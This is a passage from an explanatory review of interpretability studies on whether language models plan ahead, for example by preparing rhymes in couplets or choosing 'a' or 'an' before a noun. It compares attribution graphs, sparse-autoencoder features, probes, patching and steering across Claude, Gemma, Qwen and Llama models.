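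This matters for planning because a plan is an intermediate step. If a model goes from the sound "it" to the candidate "rabbit" and from there to the final word, a transcoder that merged these steps could connect the sound directly to the final word. The model would then appear to be improvising. Editing the model can show that a path in the graph is false, but it is much less useful for finding a path that the graph leaves out.

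More general checks give mixed results. Ameisen and colleagues compared one feature's influence on another in their graphs with the effect of removing the first feature from the model, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. When they made the same edit in the substitute model and the original model, the results were fairly similar one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The path from the newline to a word at the end of the line can cross many layers, so it needs to be tested separately.

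### One company's examples

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes, which the researchers describe as existence proofs and a biased sample. One couplet is enough to show that a model can plan a rhyme, but not how common this is. The one-quarter figure is the method's success rate, so it doesn't measure how often the model plans either.

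Nobody outside Anthropic can check the result on the same model, because the weights of Claude 3.5 Haiku are not public. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software that generates attribution graphs for open models, and other groups have since reproduced many of the general findings. But these models are much smaller than Haiku. Jacopin, for example, used models that were probably a hundredth to a thousandth of its size, and transcoders that were 10 to 2,000 times narrower than Anthropic's. A failure to find the same plan in a smaller model doesn't refute the result for Claude. Later tests of the newline in open models have produced conflicting results.

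### A definition that applies to any token

Analyzing a few poems by hand also doesn't establish what should count as a plan in other kinds of text. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) propose two criteria that a program can check largely on its own. The researchers use features from sparse autoencoders that Google trained on the feed-forward outputs of Gemma-2-2B, an open two-billion-parameter model.

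*Future-token encoding* means that a feature represents a token the model will write later. Every feature has an output direction, which the model's final layer can convert into a score for each token in the vocabulary. If the later token is among the top-scoring tokens, the feature encodes it.

*Precursor influence* concerns what the feature does. The experimenters subtract a multiple of its direction from the hidden state at an early position and let the model write the text again. The feature has precursor influence if

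- the next token changes,
- at least one token between it and the future token changes, and
- the future token no longer appears.

Nainani and colleagues call a feature that meets both criteria a planning feature. If a feature encodes a future token but affects the text only immediately before that token, they count it as improvisation. They label a feature "neither" if it encodes no future token, though it may still do necessary work, such as tracking syntax.

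Another class, "can't say," covers future tokens that already appear in the prompt, since the model may just be attending to the earlier occurrence. It also covers edits that turn the output into nonsense. In one coding problem, suppressing the features for a minus sign removed the minus sign, but the model then wrote line after line of quotation marks. The edit may have removed a plan or just broken the model.

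Testing everything would take too long. Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers with about 16,000 features each, which gives more than 40 million combinations of feature and position for a prompt of 100 tokens. (The paper's figure of 4.2 million seems to be a slip.) The search therefore has several stages:

1. For each next token, find a small set of features that recovers at least 60% of the model's prediction when all the others are set to zero. This usually leaves 20,000 to 30,000 combinations.
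2. Keep the features that encode a future token, and group those that point to the same token from the same layer and position. A group has about 50 members on average.
3. Subtract each group's directions at several strengths and check for precursor influence.
4. Work backwards through the surviving groups to find the earliest point at which removing a feature still makes the future token disappear.
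5. Test the remaining features just before the future token, to identify improvisation.

### The same couplet in a smaller model

Nainani and colleagues gave the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B the line about the carrot, and the model continued with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They ran the search for every word leading up to the rhyme, and no feature met both criteria.

Nainani and colleagues then manually examined the roughly 26,000 features behind "habit". One group responded to sounds such as "et", and another to expressions of compulsion such as "had to grab" and "must". Since a habit is something one feels compelled to do, both sound and meaning favored the word. The features that promoted "habit" had an effect only at the last step, and suppressing them didn't change the earlier words. The researchers describe improvisation as their working hypothesis.

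Finding another mechanism that could produce the rhyme is better evidence against a plan than a failed search alone. This result doesn't contradict the study of Claude, which is a different and far more capable model. The comparison shows that a model can produce a good rhyme without a plan that these methods can find.

### Planning in a line of code

The coding problems came from Mostly Basic Programming Problems, a collection of 974 short Python tasks. Nainani and colleagues took the first 60 that the instruction-tuned model solved. The search identified planning in 13 and improvisation in 11, and left the other 36 unlabeled. The model switched between planning and improvisation within a program, even from one token to the next.

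In one problem, the model had to sort a list of school subjects and marks by the second value in each pair. It wrote

`return sorted(marks, key=lambda x: x[1])`

The part after the comma makes Python sort by item 1 of each pair, which is the second value because Python counts from zero. Without it, Python would sort by subject name and the program would fail its tests.

Nainani and colleagues examined the model when it had written `sorted(marks` and was about to write the comma. Features at the word "sorted" already pointed to the token "1", which came eight tokens after the comma. When they suppressed these features, the model wrote a closing bracket instead of the comma and ended the function, and "1" never appeared. The digit 1 does not occur in the prompt, so the case does not fall in the "can't say" class. They conclude that the model wrote the comma because it was planning to write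 "1".

The edit does seem to have removed something the model needed to produce the comma. But the three conditions for precursor influence are hardly separate here. Once the model closes the bracket, the words in between have to change and "1" has no place to appear, so any edit that turned the comma into a bracket would probably have met all three, whatever the feature represented. The only evidence linking the feature to "1" is its output direction. The feature may instead represent the prompt's instruction to give the "second value". If so, suppressing it would also make the model close the bracket, even if the model had never planned a particular digit. A useful control would be to suppress unrelated features equally strongly at the same position and measure how often the model still produced the comma.

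A second example gives more reason for caution. The prompt asked for "a function to find the nth tetrahedral number" (the number of balls in a pyramid with a triangular base), and the model wrote the formula `(n * (n + 1) * (n + 2)) // 6`. Nainani and colleagues trace a plan for the "2" in this formula to a first-layer feature at the word "find" in the prompt. But the hidden state at "find" can't depend on later words, so it is the same whatever the model is asked to find and cannot contain a plan for this formula. Suppressing the feature still produced a different program without a "2", so a feature can meet the criteria for planning without being a plan.

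A result from the base model is harder to attribute to damage from the edit. On the same problem, the untuned Gemma-2-2B had features for both "2" and a minus sign, and wrote a wrong formula with a minus sign. Suppressing the minus-sign features made it write the correct formula, which would be unlikely if the edit had merely damaged the model.

Nainani and colleagues also compared the base and tuned models on the labelled problems. The base model solved all 11 on which the tuned model had improvised, but only 7 of the 13 on which it had planned. They infer that tuning refines planning that already exists. But the 13 problems may simply have been harder, and tuning may have helped with them for other reasons.

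### How the criteria could miss a plan

The search assumes that a plan for a token appears as a direction that promotes that token. A model might instead represent only a rhyme sound or a concept that it turns into a word later. In a Spanish test by Hanna and Ameisen, Qwen-3 models that were about to write "el pulpo" ("the octopus") had features that responded to the animal's name in English. A search for features that promote "pulpo" could easily have missed them.

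The search also covers only tokens that the model goes on to write. If "rabbit" features had been active in Gemma at the newline but the model had then written "habit", those features would not have counted as future-token encoding. Yet finding two candidate words was one of the most striking results in Claude.

Precursor influence is also strict in requiring the next token to change. Suppose a plan raises the probability of "like" from 60% to 90%. Without the plan, "like" is still the most probable word, so greedy decoding still produces it and the test shows no effect at that point. A plan that works through many small changes in probability could fail the test at every word. The remaining conditions exclude forward planning without backward planning, such as an early commitment to "Austin" that leaves the word "is" unchanged.

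The tools could also miss a plan. The autoencoders read only the outputs of the feed-forward blocks, so they may miss information that attention carries by itself. Google had also trained them on the base model, while the main experiments used the tuned one. If the model stores the same plan at two positions, suppressing it at one may change nothing. Nainani and colleagues list several of these assumptions and do not present their definition as complete. For the couplet, their result makes it unlikely that Gemma-2-2B committed strongly to "habit" early on, but the model could still have prepared for the sound of the rhyme.

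## Do the methods agree about the choice between "a" and "an"?

The choice between "a" and "an" is a much simpler case than rhyme. A model writing a line of verse has several words in which to prepare for the rhyme, so it is hard to tell when any preparation began. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the model has only the article to write before the noun, and "an" is right only if the next word begins with a vowel sound. Researchers have studied this choice with all four kinds of evidence, though seldom in the same model.

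### The neuron behind "an"

In *We Found An Neuron in GPT-2*, Miller and Neo (2023) looked for the part of GPT-2 Large that produces "an". Their prompt ended with "I climbed up the apple tree and picked", after a similar sentence about a pear. The model gave "an" a probability of 64%, but switched to "a" when they changed "apple" to "lemon". They copied the activations of individual neurons from the apple run into the lemon run. Copying a single neuron's activation in layer 31 restored half of the difference in score between "an" and "a". That neuron's output direction closely matches the token "an", so activating it raises the token's score directly.

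This explains the last step of the choice but not what activates the neuron. In *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) found attention heads that activate such neurons only in particular contexts. One head helps produce the second "as" in phrases like "as early as", but is inactive before the "as" in "such as". A head that responded to talk of financial records could activate an "an" neuron in the same way, without the model representing "accountant" at all. Researchers have to rule out this explanation to show that a model plans the noun.

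Miller and Neo also found that GPT-2 Large rarely chose "an". In a sample of about 10 million tokens, "an" occurred 12,000 times but was the model's top prediction only 1,500 times. They suggest that smaller models default to "a" because it is more common. This default affects nearly all the later results.

### What the Qwen-3 models write

Hanna and Ameisen added descriptions of 350 concrete nouns to their 108 professions. Of the 458 nouns, 353 take "a", so a model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time. They therefore measured recall separately for each article, counting only the prompts that require that article.

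They also built two similar tasks. One has 360 small subtraction problems, in which the model has to write "is" before 1 and "are" before any other number. The other has 411 descriptions in Spanish, where the article is "el" or "la" depending on the noun's gender.

Every Qwen-3 model had a recall above 80% for "a". The less common forms separated the models by size.

| Qwen-3 model | Recall of "an" | Recall of "is" | Features for the coming noun on "an" prompts |
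|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B and 1.7B | None | Very poor | Very few |
| 4B | Partial | Just below chance | Many when the model is right, fewer when it is wrong |
| 8B | Higher, but below that of 14B | Perfect | Many when the model is right, fewer when it is wrong |
| 14B | Above 80% | Perfect | Many in both cases |

The 8B model always chose "is" correctly, so errors such as "there are 1 dog" come mainly from the smaller models. The Spanish results were weaker, with recall of "la" no higher than 60% at any model size.

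The prompts may have made "an" harder to choose. Each began with a completed example, such as a description ending in "a biologist", to show the model that an article should come next. Hanna and Ameisen drew these examples at random from the dataset, so most contained "a", and a small model might have copied it. Training matters as well as size. Among models with at least 1.7 billion parameters, the base models had somewhat higher recall of "an" than the instruction-tuned ones, but the tuned models did far better on "is". Hanna and Ameisen's explanation is that the article task resembles ordinary text, whereas instruction tuning focuses on mathematics.

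### Features for a noun that has not appeared

The recall figures don't show whether the 14B model chooses the article from the upcoming noun or by a shortcut from the description. Hanna and Ameisen's attribution graphs are evidence that it uses the noun. At the word "is" in the accountant prompt, the graph contains features for accounting and for words that begin with "acc". These features strengthen others that promote "an".

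To test this across the dataset, they had a program pick out the planning features for each prompt. A feature qualified if it was active at the last word of the prompt and either promoted the expected noun (or its beginning) or had that noun in at least five of the ten texts that activated it most. They set these features to zero where a model had chosen the right article and multiplied them by five where it had chosen the wrong one.

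Setting the features to zero made "an" less likely on prompts that required it, and multiplying them made it much more likely. Neither edit had much effect on prompts that required "a". Hanna and Ameisen repeated both edits on randomly chosen features that were active at the same position. Setting random features to zero occasionally hurt performance somewhat, but multiplying them did not improve it.

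The default towards "a" can explain why the effects were one-sided. Suppose a model with no information about the noun favours "a" by 8 to 1, and a noun feature changes the odds by a factor of 64 in favour of its own article. The feature for "accountant" then reverses the odds to 8 to 1 for "an", a probability of 89%. Deleting it brings "an" down to 11%, so the model wrongly writes "a". The feature for "bookkeeper" raises the odds for "a" to 512 to 1, a probability of 99.8%. Deleting it still leaves "a" at 89%, so the output doesn't change.

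These numbers are invented, but Hanna and Ameisen did find about as many planning features on "a" prompts as on "an" prompts. Information about the noun seems to be present in both cases but to matter mainly for "an". A correct "a" is therefore poor evidence of planning, even in a model that plans. The edits in the subtraction task also affected only one of the two words, "is" and not "are". In that task, the "is" prompts also had more planning features, and the models made no mistakes on "are" that the multiplication could have corrected.

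An "accountant" feature might also raise the score of "an" directly, without the model using the noun to choose the article, if the feature's output direction happened to resemble that of "an". Hanna and Ameisen tested this by editing the planning features while holding all other features at their original values, which leaves only the direct effect. Under this constraint, deleting the planning features did less harm, and multiplying them made performance worse as often as better. Most of the effect must therefore pass through other features, such as those that promote "an".

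The definition of a planning feature is the weak point. An accounting feature could be active only because the prompt is about financial records, and it could promote "an" because that article is common in texts about accounting. This would be the same shortcut as before, carried out by a feature instead of an attention head. The "acc" features are better evidence because they promote the beginning of a specific word. A stricter test would use words with nearly the same meaning but different articles, such as "lawyer" and "attorney". If boosting features specific to "attorney" produced "an" and boosting those specific to "lawyer" produced "a", the topic could not explain the difference.

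Multiplying the planning features by five often corrected the mid-sized models (4B and 8B) on prompts where they had wrongly written "a". These models had the connection from noun to article but did not activate it strongly enough. Someone who saw only their output would have concluded that they lacked any mechanism for planning.

### Reading the noun before the article

Kim and Lee studied the same choice in ordinary text, using Wikipedia sentences that contain "a" or "an". They tested three instruction-tuned models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They applied a version of Future Lens, the method for reading later tokens from a single hidden state, at the position just before "a" or "an". In the late layers, the word after "a" or "an" was among the five highest-scoring tokens in about 90% of cases.

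The probe could compute little on its own. It could only rotate or reflect the hidden state and add a fixed offset, and the model's own output layer then produced the word. Kim and Lee kept only examples where the model correctly predicted both the article and the following word, so the 90% applies to fairly predictable text.

The control experiment replaced the article with a random word from similar sentences and applied the same filter. Later experiments repeated the test on a much larger Llama model and on models trained for French and Italian, where an article's form can also depend on the next sound (French "le livre" but "l'école").

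| Model | Following word in top five, articles | Following word in top five, random words | Choices reversed by steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, English | 81.8% | 45.1% | 86.1% |
| Lucie-7B, French | 94.8% | 57.0% | 74.9% |
| Minerva-7B, Italian | 91.4% | 36.9% | 66.3% |

The gap between articles and random words is large, but it may overstate how much the models prepare for articles in particular. An article gives little information about which noun will follow, so whatever makes the noun predictable must already be in the earlier text, whereas a random word often helps predict the next one. One of Kim and Lee's control examples is "atomic" in "sub-atomic particles", where "atomic" is a strong clue to "particles" but comes too late for the probe. Positions before "the" would make a better control, because "the" is as uninformative as "a" but its spelling doesn't depend on the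 noun. If nouns were just as readable there, the models would be predicting them whether or not the choice of article required it.

The last column of the table comes from a causal test. Kim and Lee first trained a classifier to separate words that begin with a vowel sound from other words, using the model's vectors for them. They trained it on words like "apple" and "banana", whose spelling matches their sound, and tested it on exceptions like "hour" and "university". The classifier got at least 95% of the exceptions right in each of the three smaller models, so the direction it found tracks sound and not just spelling.

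They then ran the Future Lens map backwards to find the matching direction, s, in the hidden state before the article. With h for the hidden state, they changed only its component along s:

edited state = h − (h · s)s + αs

The second term removes the existing component, and α is the component's average value before the other article. At the best layer, this edit reversed the choice of article in 84% to 90% of cases in the three smaller models.

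Kim and Lee conclude that the models forecast the word after the article and choose "a" or "an" to match its sound. Their edit certainly changes the article, but it may not change any forecast. They trained the map on examples in which the article always matched the following word, so a hidden state that is about to produce "an" also indicates that the following word starts with a vowel sound. The map may have learned to rely on this. If so, running the map backwards would recover a direction for "an" itself, and changing that direction would switch the article whether or not the model used a forecast of the noun.

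The layers where steering works fit both explanations. In the 70-billion-parameter model, steering worked only in the final layers, after the noun first became readable. We would expect this if the noun determined the article, but the final layers are also where a model's next token is easiest to change directly. It would help to measure how similar the steering direction is to the one that separates "an" from "a" in the output layer, and to check whether the edit changes the forecast noun as well as the article. Kim and Lee acknowledge that they have not identified the exact computations.

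The two studies support each other well, because Kim and Lee show that the noun can be read from models in several families on everyday text, while Hanna and Ameisen edit features for the noun itself. Asking the models would have been less useful. When Kim and Lee asked whether an invented noun began with a vowel sound, changing the sound direction had only weak and inconsistent effects on the answer, although it reliably changed the article.

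### Steering an answer towards another noun

Maar and colleagues used question answering to study the choice of article. They paired nouns of the same kind that take different articles, such as "elephant" and "whale", and wrote questions that suggested one noun or the other. They computed steering vectors as they had for rhymes, using 13 questions per noun, and added them at a single position near the end of new questions.

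In all 23 models, steering a question that suggested a noun like "elephant" towards a noun like "whale" made "an" less common and "a" more common, and steering the other way did the reverse. The target noun also became more common. But when the question strongly suggested the original noun, the target appeared much less often than it did in answers to questions that suggested the target. Steering worked better on neutral questions that either noun could answer, such as "What large mammal is endangered?" Maar and colleagues suggest that when a question is informative, the model spreads its preparation over several positions, and their edit changes only one of them.

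The article changes before the noun appears, which could result from backward planning or from the steering vector acting on the article directly. The two nouns in each pair always take different articles, so the vector may contain information about the article as well as the noun. If it changed "an" to "a" directly, the new article would then make "whale" a better continuation than "elephant". If steering between nouns with the same article, such as "elephant" and "owl", also changed the noun, that change would have to come from something else in the vector.

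In the question about lost keys, typing the verb without steering did not change the number. The same may not be true of articles, which can have a large effect on the noun.

### Forcing the wrong article

Hanna and Ameisen measured that effect by supplying the article themselves. When they supplied the correct article, models with more than 4 billion parameters produced the expected noun over 80% of the time. When they supplied the wrong one, even the best models produced that noun only 30% to 40% of the time. Hanna and Ameisen interpret these ungrammatical results, such as "a accountant", as signs of a plan strong enough to make the model produce the noun despite the wrong article.

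An improvising model could make the same mistake. The prompt still describes someone who handles financial records, and "accountant" fits that description best. If the model gives more weight to the description than to the article, it will write "accountant" without having chosen the word earlier.

The subtraction task gives another reason to doubt that persistence measures the strength of a plan. After the wrong verb, the smaller models still gave the correct number nearly every time. The 14B and 32B models were much less accurate, and after an incorrect "is" they tended to answer 1, whatever the subtraction required. If persistence showed planning, the smaller models would be the best planners, yet they were the worst at choosing the verb. It seems more likely that the larger models have a stronger tendency to make the verb and number agree, and will change either word to do so.

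This test clearly shows that the small models could do the arithmetic. They failed to write "is" because they did not use the answer in time.

### Is "an accountant" one stored phrase?

A sceptic could accept that "accountant" features promote "an" and still deny that this is planning. The model may process "an accountant" as one long word made up of several tokens. Writing "an" would then be just the first step in producing a phrase the model had already selected, as "New" is the first step in producing "New York".

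Agreement is easy to learn as a phrase when the words are adjacent. *Tabula nearly rasa* (2019) tested agreement between German articles and nouns with a model that only counted short word sequences. The model did well when the article and noun were adjacent, because such pairs are frequent, but performed at chance when other words came between them.

Hanna and Ameisen reply with the example "there is 1 dog", which the model is much less likely to have stored as a unit. The model has to subtract before it can choose the correct verb, and features for "1" help to produce "is". The example is persuasive evidence against the model recalling complete sentences, but "is 1" could still be a familiar pair that it selects after subtracting. To choose the verb, the model also has to determine only whether the answer is singular, not the exact number.

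Two other results are better evidence against a fixed phrase. When Hanna and Ameisen boosted the planning features in the middle of simple children's stories, the models often produced the noun but seldom put "a" or "an" before it. If the features represented the whole phrase, the models should usually have produced the article too. In Kim and Lee's wug test, the models matched articles to invented tokens, for which no stored phrase could exist. This was not foresight, though, because the token was already in the prompt.

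Together, these results suggest that the larger models represent the noun and the article separately and connect them when the context requires an article. Some stored phrases may still contribute, but they could also meet Hanna and Ameisen's definition, because a representation of "York" that leads a model to write "New" causes both a later word and a context that suits it. A definition that excludes such cases would have to require more distance, or more than one possible route to the later word.

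### Beyond the next word but one

English articles can only test lookahead to the next word, because their form depends on that word alone. To write "an experienced bookkeeper", a model has to anticipate "experienced", but the noun doesn't affect the article. German would allow a harder test, since its articles agree with the noun even when adverbs and adjectives come between them. To choose the right article, a model would need to anticipate the noun's gender several words early.

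Even when the planned word is the next one, the mechanism varies between tasks. In Spanish, Hanna and Ameisen found few planning features, and editing them had little effect. They attribute this mainly to Qwen-3 being less capable in Spanish than in English and Chinese. Kim and Lee got better results in French and Italian using models made for those languages, but their tasks also depended on sound, whereas the choice between "el" and "la" generally depends on gender.

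Hanna and Ameisen had more success with Chinese measure words, which come between a number and a noun, like "loaves" in "two loaves of bread". They used ten sentences, each requiring a different measure word, and replaced the planning features of one sentence with those of another. The weakest model then produced the other sentence's measure word in about 20% of cases, and the strongest did so in 52%. The success rate roughly halved when they allowed only direct effects. Some measure words are close in meaning to their nouns, so a noun feature may promote them without an intermediate step. The experiment is small, but it extends the result to a choice with many possible answers and no default as simple as "a".

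Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models learn to plan piecemeal, starting with the common cases that matter most for predicting text. Maar and colleagues similarly found that the attention heads that carry rhyme information in Gemma 2 9B contribute little to question answering. Ma and Rui also report that being able to read a plan from a model does not guarantee that there is a position where changing the hidden state redirects the output. A model that prepares "an" for "accountant" may therefore have no comparable mechanism for the end of a sentence, and its success with articles is weak evidence that it plans further ahead.

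## Why do studies of rhyming reach opposite conclusions?

Some researchers report that every model they tested plans its rhymes, while others find no evidence of planning. The table compares seven studies. "Newline" means the line break before the line that has to rhyme, and "B" stands for billions of parameters.

| Study | Models | Position changed | Tool | Measure | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
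| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku (size not public) | Newline | Transcoder features | Last word and the words before it | Plans a word and prepares for it |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1B to 32B | Last word of first line; newline | Steering vectors | New rhyme; regeneration | All plan, but the newline matters only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B |
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | Positions before the rhyme | Autoencoder features | Loss of the rhyme word and change in earlier words | Improvises (one couplet) |
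| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6B to 14B | End of first line | Transcoder features | New rhyme; whether the new wording favours it | Larger models plan forward, but hardly backward |
| Ma and Rui | 14 models, 0.6B to 70B | Last word of first line; newline | Activation patching | New rhyme | The newline matters only in Gemma 3 27B |
| Jacopin, *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* | Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B | Each token of the prompt | Transcoder features | Probability of the injected word | Only the token just before the rhyme matters |
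| Jacopin, *Planning or Improvisation?* | Four models, 0.6B to 2.6B | Each token of the prompt | Transcoder features; patching | Probability of the injected word; rhyme of whole new lines | No plan found at the newline |

These verdicts conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers edited different positions in different models and set different standards for planning.

### A readable rhyme that most models don't use

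Ma and Rui studied the newline in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. They first tested whether the upcoming rhyme word could be predicted from the hidden state there. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 1,200 couplets, and each model replaced the second lines with its own. Ma and Rui trained linear probes on 1,000 of these couplets to predict the model's rhyme word from the hidden state at one layer and position, then tested them on the other 200.

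On ordinary text, similar probes predicted the token eight places ahead no better than word frequencies alone would. Probes at the newline predicted the rhyme word far more accurately, even though it came about eight tokens later on average. They also did much better than probes at the early words of the second line, which are closer to the rhyme. So information about the rhyme is concentrated at the end of the first line, where later positions could access it, rather than simply building up as the second line proceeds.

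The newline's advantage over the first token of the second line grew with model size. In Gemma 3, the largest accuracy gap at any layer rose from 0.11 in the 1B model to 0.38 in the 27B model. In Qwen3 and Llama 3, the gap was clearly above zero in the largest model of each family but not in models of 8B or smaller.

Ma and Rui point out that the newline may contain this information only because it attends to the word before it, and that later positions might not use it. They tested this by patching, which here means replacing a position's hidden states at every layer with those from a paired prompt. They used five pairs, including one whose first lines end in "fright" and "fear". Each prompt also supplied the first three words of the second line, for example "and hoped that". The model completed each pair 20 times, for 100 lines per model and position. The table shows how often the completed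 line took the other prompt's rhyme.

| Model | Last word of first line replaced | Newline replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Qwen3 14B | 63% | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |

No model except Gemma 3 27B exceeded 7% at the newline. Three Qwen3 models reached 7%, which is statistically distinguishable from zero, although a caption in the paper implies otherwise. One of them was the 0.6B model, which used the new rhyme only 1% of the time even when the last word changed, so the 7% probably consists of accidental rhymes.

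With Gemma 3 27B, the rhyme followed the altered newline in two thirds of the lines, even though the first line still ended in "fright" and the model could have attended to that word instead.

### How the rhyme reaches the newline in Gemma 3 27B

Ma and Rui also patched one layer at a time. A patch at one layer can only affect later layers. If replacing the last word's state at layer 35 changes nothing, the second line doesn't depend on what that state contains from layer 35 onwards.

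In Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers, patching the last word worked well in the early layers, but the effect dropped sharply near layer 30. Patching the newline became effective at about the same depth and peaked at 63% at layer 33. Ma and Rui call this a handoff, in which the rhyme information moves from the last word to the newline and the later layers read it there. In Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, the last word remained the effective position, and patching the newline did almost nothing at any layer.

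Steering vectors showed the same difference between models as patching. In Gemma 3 27B, steering at the newline produced the new rhyme in 85% to 95% of lines across layers 30 to 40, while in the other two models it had no noticeable effect. The choice between patching and steering therefore doesn't explain why these models differ.

Ma and Rui replaced the output of one attention head at a time at the newline, in layers 27 to 45, to find out which heads move the rhyme information. No single head had a measurable effect. They then ranked the heads by how strongly they attended from the newline to the last word, and replaced several at once. Replacing the top three had almost no effect, but replacing the top five produced the new rhyme in 46% of lines.

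In a stricter version, Ma and Rui first ran the original prompt with only the last word's state replaced and saved each head's output at the newline. In a second run, they left the last word unchanged and inserted only the saved outputs, so any effect must have passed from the last word through those heads to the newline. Inserting the outputs of the same five heads, all in layers 28 and 30, produced the new rhyme in 57% of lines, about 90% of the effect of replacing the newline's entire state at the best single layer. Replacing the outputs of random sets of heads, a control set linked to the comma before the newline, or feed-forward blocks had no effect.

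This is unusually detailed evidence about how information moves, but it may not show that the model chose a rhyming word in advance. Three of the five heads direct at least 95% of their attention to the last word of the first line, and they may simply copy its sound to the newline. The model would then have the sound "-ight" available there without having chosen "night". Ma and Rui counted only how the lines ended, so their result also doesn't show whether the model chose the words in between to suit the new rhyme.

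Five pairs of prompts is a very small sample. At the best layer, the success rate varied from 40% to 90% between pairs, and the 95% interval for the average was 48% to 78%. Repeating each prompt 20 times does little to reduce this uncertainty, because the repeats share the same words. The difference between 67% and at most 7% is large enough to hold up with other prompts, but the best number of heads may change. Using five to nine heads gave rates from 44% to 57%, and using 15 reduced the rate to 32%, so another number could easily have worked best with different couplets.

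Gemma 3 27B doesn't need the newline to rhyme either. When Maar and colleagues prevented the model from attending to it, the model could still rhyme by using the last word. The model seems to use the newline by preference, and the newline can override the last word, but the last word can substitute for it.

### How Qwen-3 models find a rhyme

Hanna and Ameisen studied a family of models in which the newline has little effect, and traced what these models do instead. They used 985 opening lines from Qwen-3 32B, covering 43 topics. For each smaller model, they computed attribution graphs for up to 100 couplets that the model had completed with a rhyme.

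In one example, Qwen-3 14B followed the line "Fury burns where calm once stayed" with "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". The graph shows little preparation for the rhyme at the start of the second line. About halfway through, features became active that usually appear two to four tokens before a line break. These led the model to attend to the end of the first line, where features for the sound of "stayed" were active, and to bring that sound information into the second line, which raised the probability of "laid".

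Hanna and Ameisen tested this account by editing the features. When they strengthened the near-end features early in the second line, all but the smallest model rhymed more than two tokens too soon. Some kept rhyming, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". When they reversed these features, the larger models rhymed fewer than 20% of the couplets they had originally rhymed. The edited lines still read fluently, so the edit had not simply damaged the models.

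This mechanism fits the patching results well, because a model that retrieves the sound from the end of the first line when the rhyme is nearly due doesn't need to store it at the newline. The mechanism also looks much more like improvisation than like the process in Claude, although the model starts computing the rhyme a few words before the last one.

### Does the new wording suit the new rhyme?

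In their steering experiment, Hanna and Ameisen multiplied the original rhyme's features by −3 and a different rhyme's features by 7. The 8B and 14B models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, or up to 60% if words that share only a vowel count as rhymes. In these two models, steered lines also diverged from the originals earlier than lines that differed only through random sampling.

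This counts as forward planning by their definition, but the new words in the middle of the line made the new rhyme no more likely than the original words did. When Hanna and Ameisen kept the new words but turned the steering off, the models went back to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time.

Maar and colleagues' regeneration test hides the first line and compares the result with chance, so a topic shared by both lines can raise the score. Hanna and Ameisen compare two middles that follow the same first line, so a shared topic gives neither an advantage.

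Their comparison also has a weakness, because it depends on how well the edit imitates a plan. Qwen-3 represents a rhyme through separate features for its vowel and its final consonant, and the automatic search missed a fair number of them. An incomplete edit might change the last word but affect the earlier words only haphazardly. The model would then appear to lack backward planning even if its own, complete representation of the rhyme shaped the line.

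A ceiling effect is unlikely to have hidden much preparation. Steering succeeded only about 40% of the time, so wording in the middle of the line that strongly suggested the new rhyme should have raised the rate visibly. Slight preparation could have gone unnoticed.

### Preparing the last phrase

Some graphs for Qwen-3 14B did contain features for a particular word before the model wrote it. In a line that ended with "in the night", for example, a feature promoting "night" was active before the model reached that word and helped produce the phrase leading up to it. Hanna and Ameisen call this local planning because it covers a short phrase rather than the whole line.

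To see whether such features could change the words before their target, the researchers activated them in fragments of simple children's stories. In one story, the model originally wrote that a girl "saw a cat and started to follow it". When the researchers strengthened the "night" feature, it wrote that she "saw a cat in the night". Strengthening the "dream" feature often led to phrases such as "a recurring dream".

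Hanna and Ameisen counted a case as successful if the text contained the target word and the wording before it was coherent and had changed to suit it. Larger models succeeded more often, but the best, Qwen-3 14B, did so in only 10% of cases. When the edit was too strong, the models inserted the word where it didn't belong or repeated it, as in "day of day day day". The features also occurred in only a small minority of couplets, so the results are tentative evidence of a mechanism that may become more common in larger models.

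Local planning matters for the disagreement because it can be enough to pass the regeneration test, which removes only the last word.

### An effect one token before the rhyme

Jacopin's two studies concern much smaller models. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* first appeared as a replication of the Claude result on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In one poem, the third line ends in "about" and the fourth stops after "And found a hidden passage", so the next word has to complete the rhyme.

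Jacopin's edit to the rhyme features in Gemma, like Anthropic's in Claude, worked at only one token of the prompt. In Claude that token was the newline, several words before the rhyme, but in Gemma it was the final token, where the model was about to output the rhyme word anyway.

In July 2026, Jacopin corrected this in a note added to the paper, explaining that its "planning site" is the final token of the prompt, whereas Anthropic's is the newline. Jacopin also reported that further tests found the newline inert in both models. The paper had therefore replicated the presence of a single effective position, but at a different location. Jacopin also withdrew an analysis that had seemed to show rhyme features active at the final token. The software had read the network's state at the wrong point, and after Jacopin fixed this, the activations were exactly zero. The steering results did not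 depend on that analysis.

The correction also affects how to interpret the failures of the other methods in the same paper. The steering vectors and patches that failed to redirect a rhyme in Gemma 2 2B acted at the final token of the prompt. These failures don't contradict the success of Maar and colleagues, who steered at the end of the first line and found that its last word was usually the best place to do so.

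### Testing the newline in small models

In September 2026, *Planning or Improvisation?* followed this up with a larger test of Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B and two Qwen3 models, in seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme. In each combination, the edit worked at only one position, which was the final token in six cases and the token before it in the seventh. The edit made the injected word likely enough to change the model's output in only two of the combinations.

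Jacopin also reanalysed 444 pairings of a prompt with an alternative rhyme. The edit had a detectable effect in 247 of them, and in all 247 the effect was greatest at the final token.

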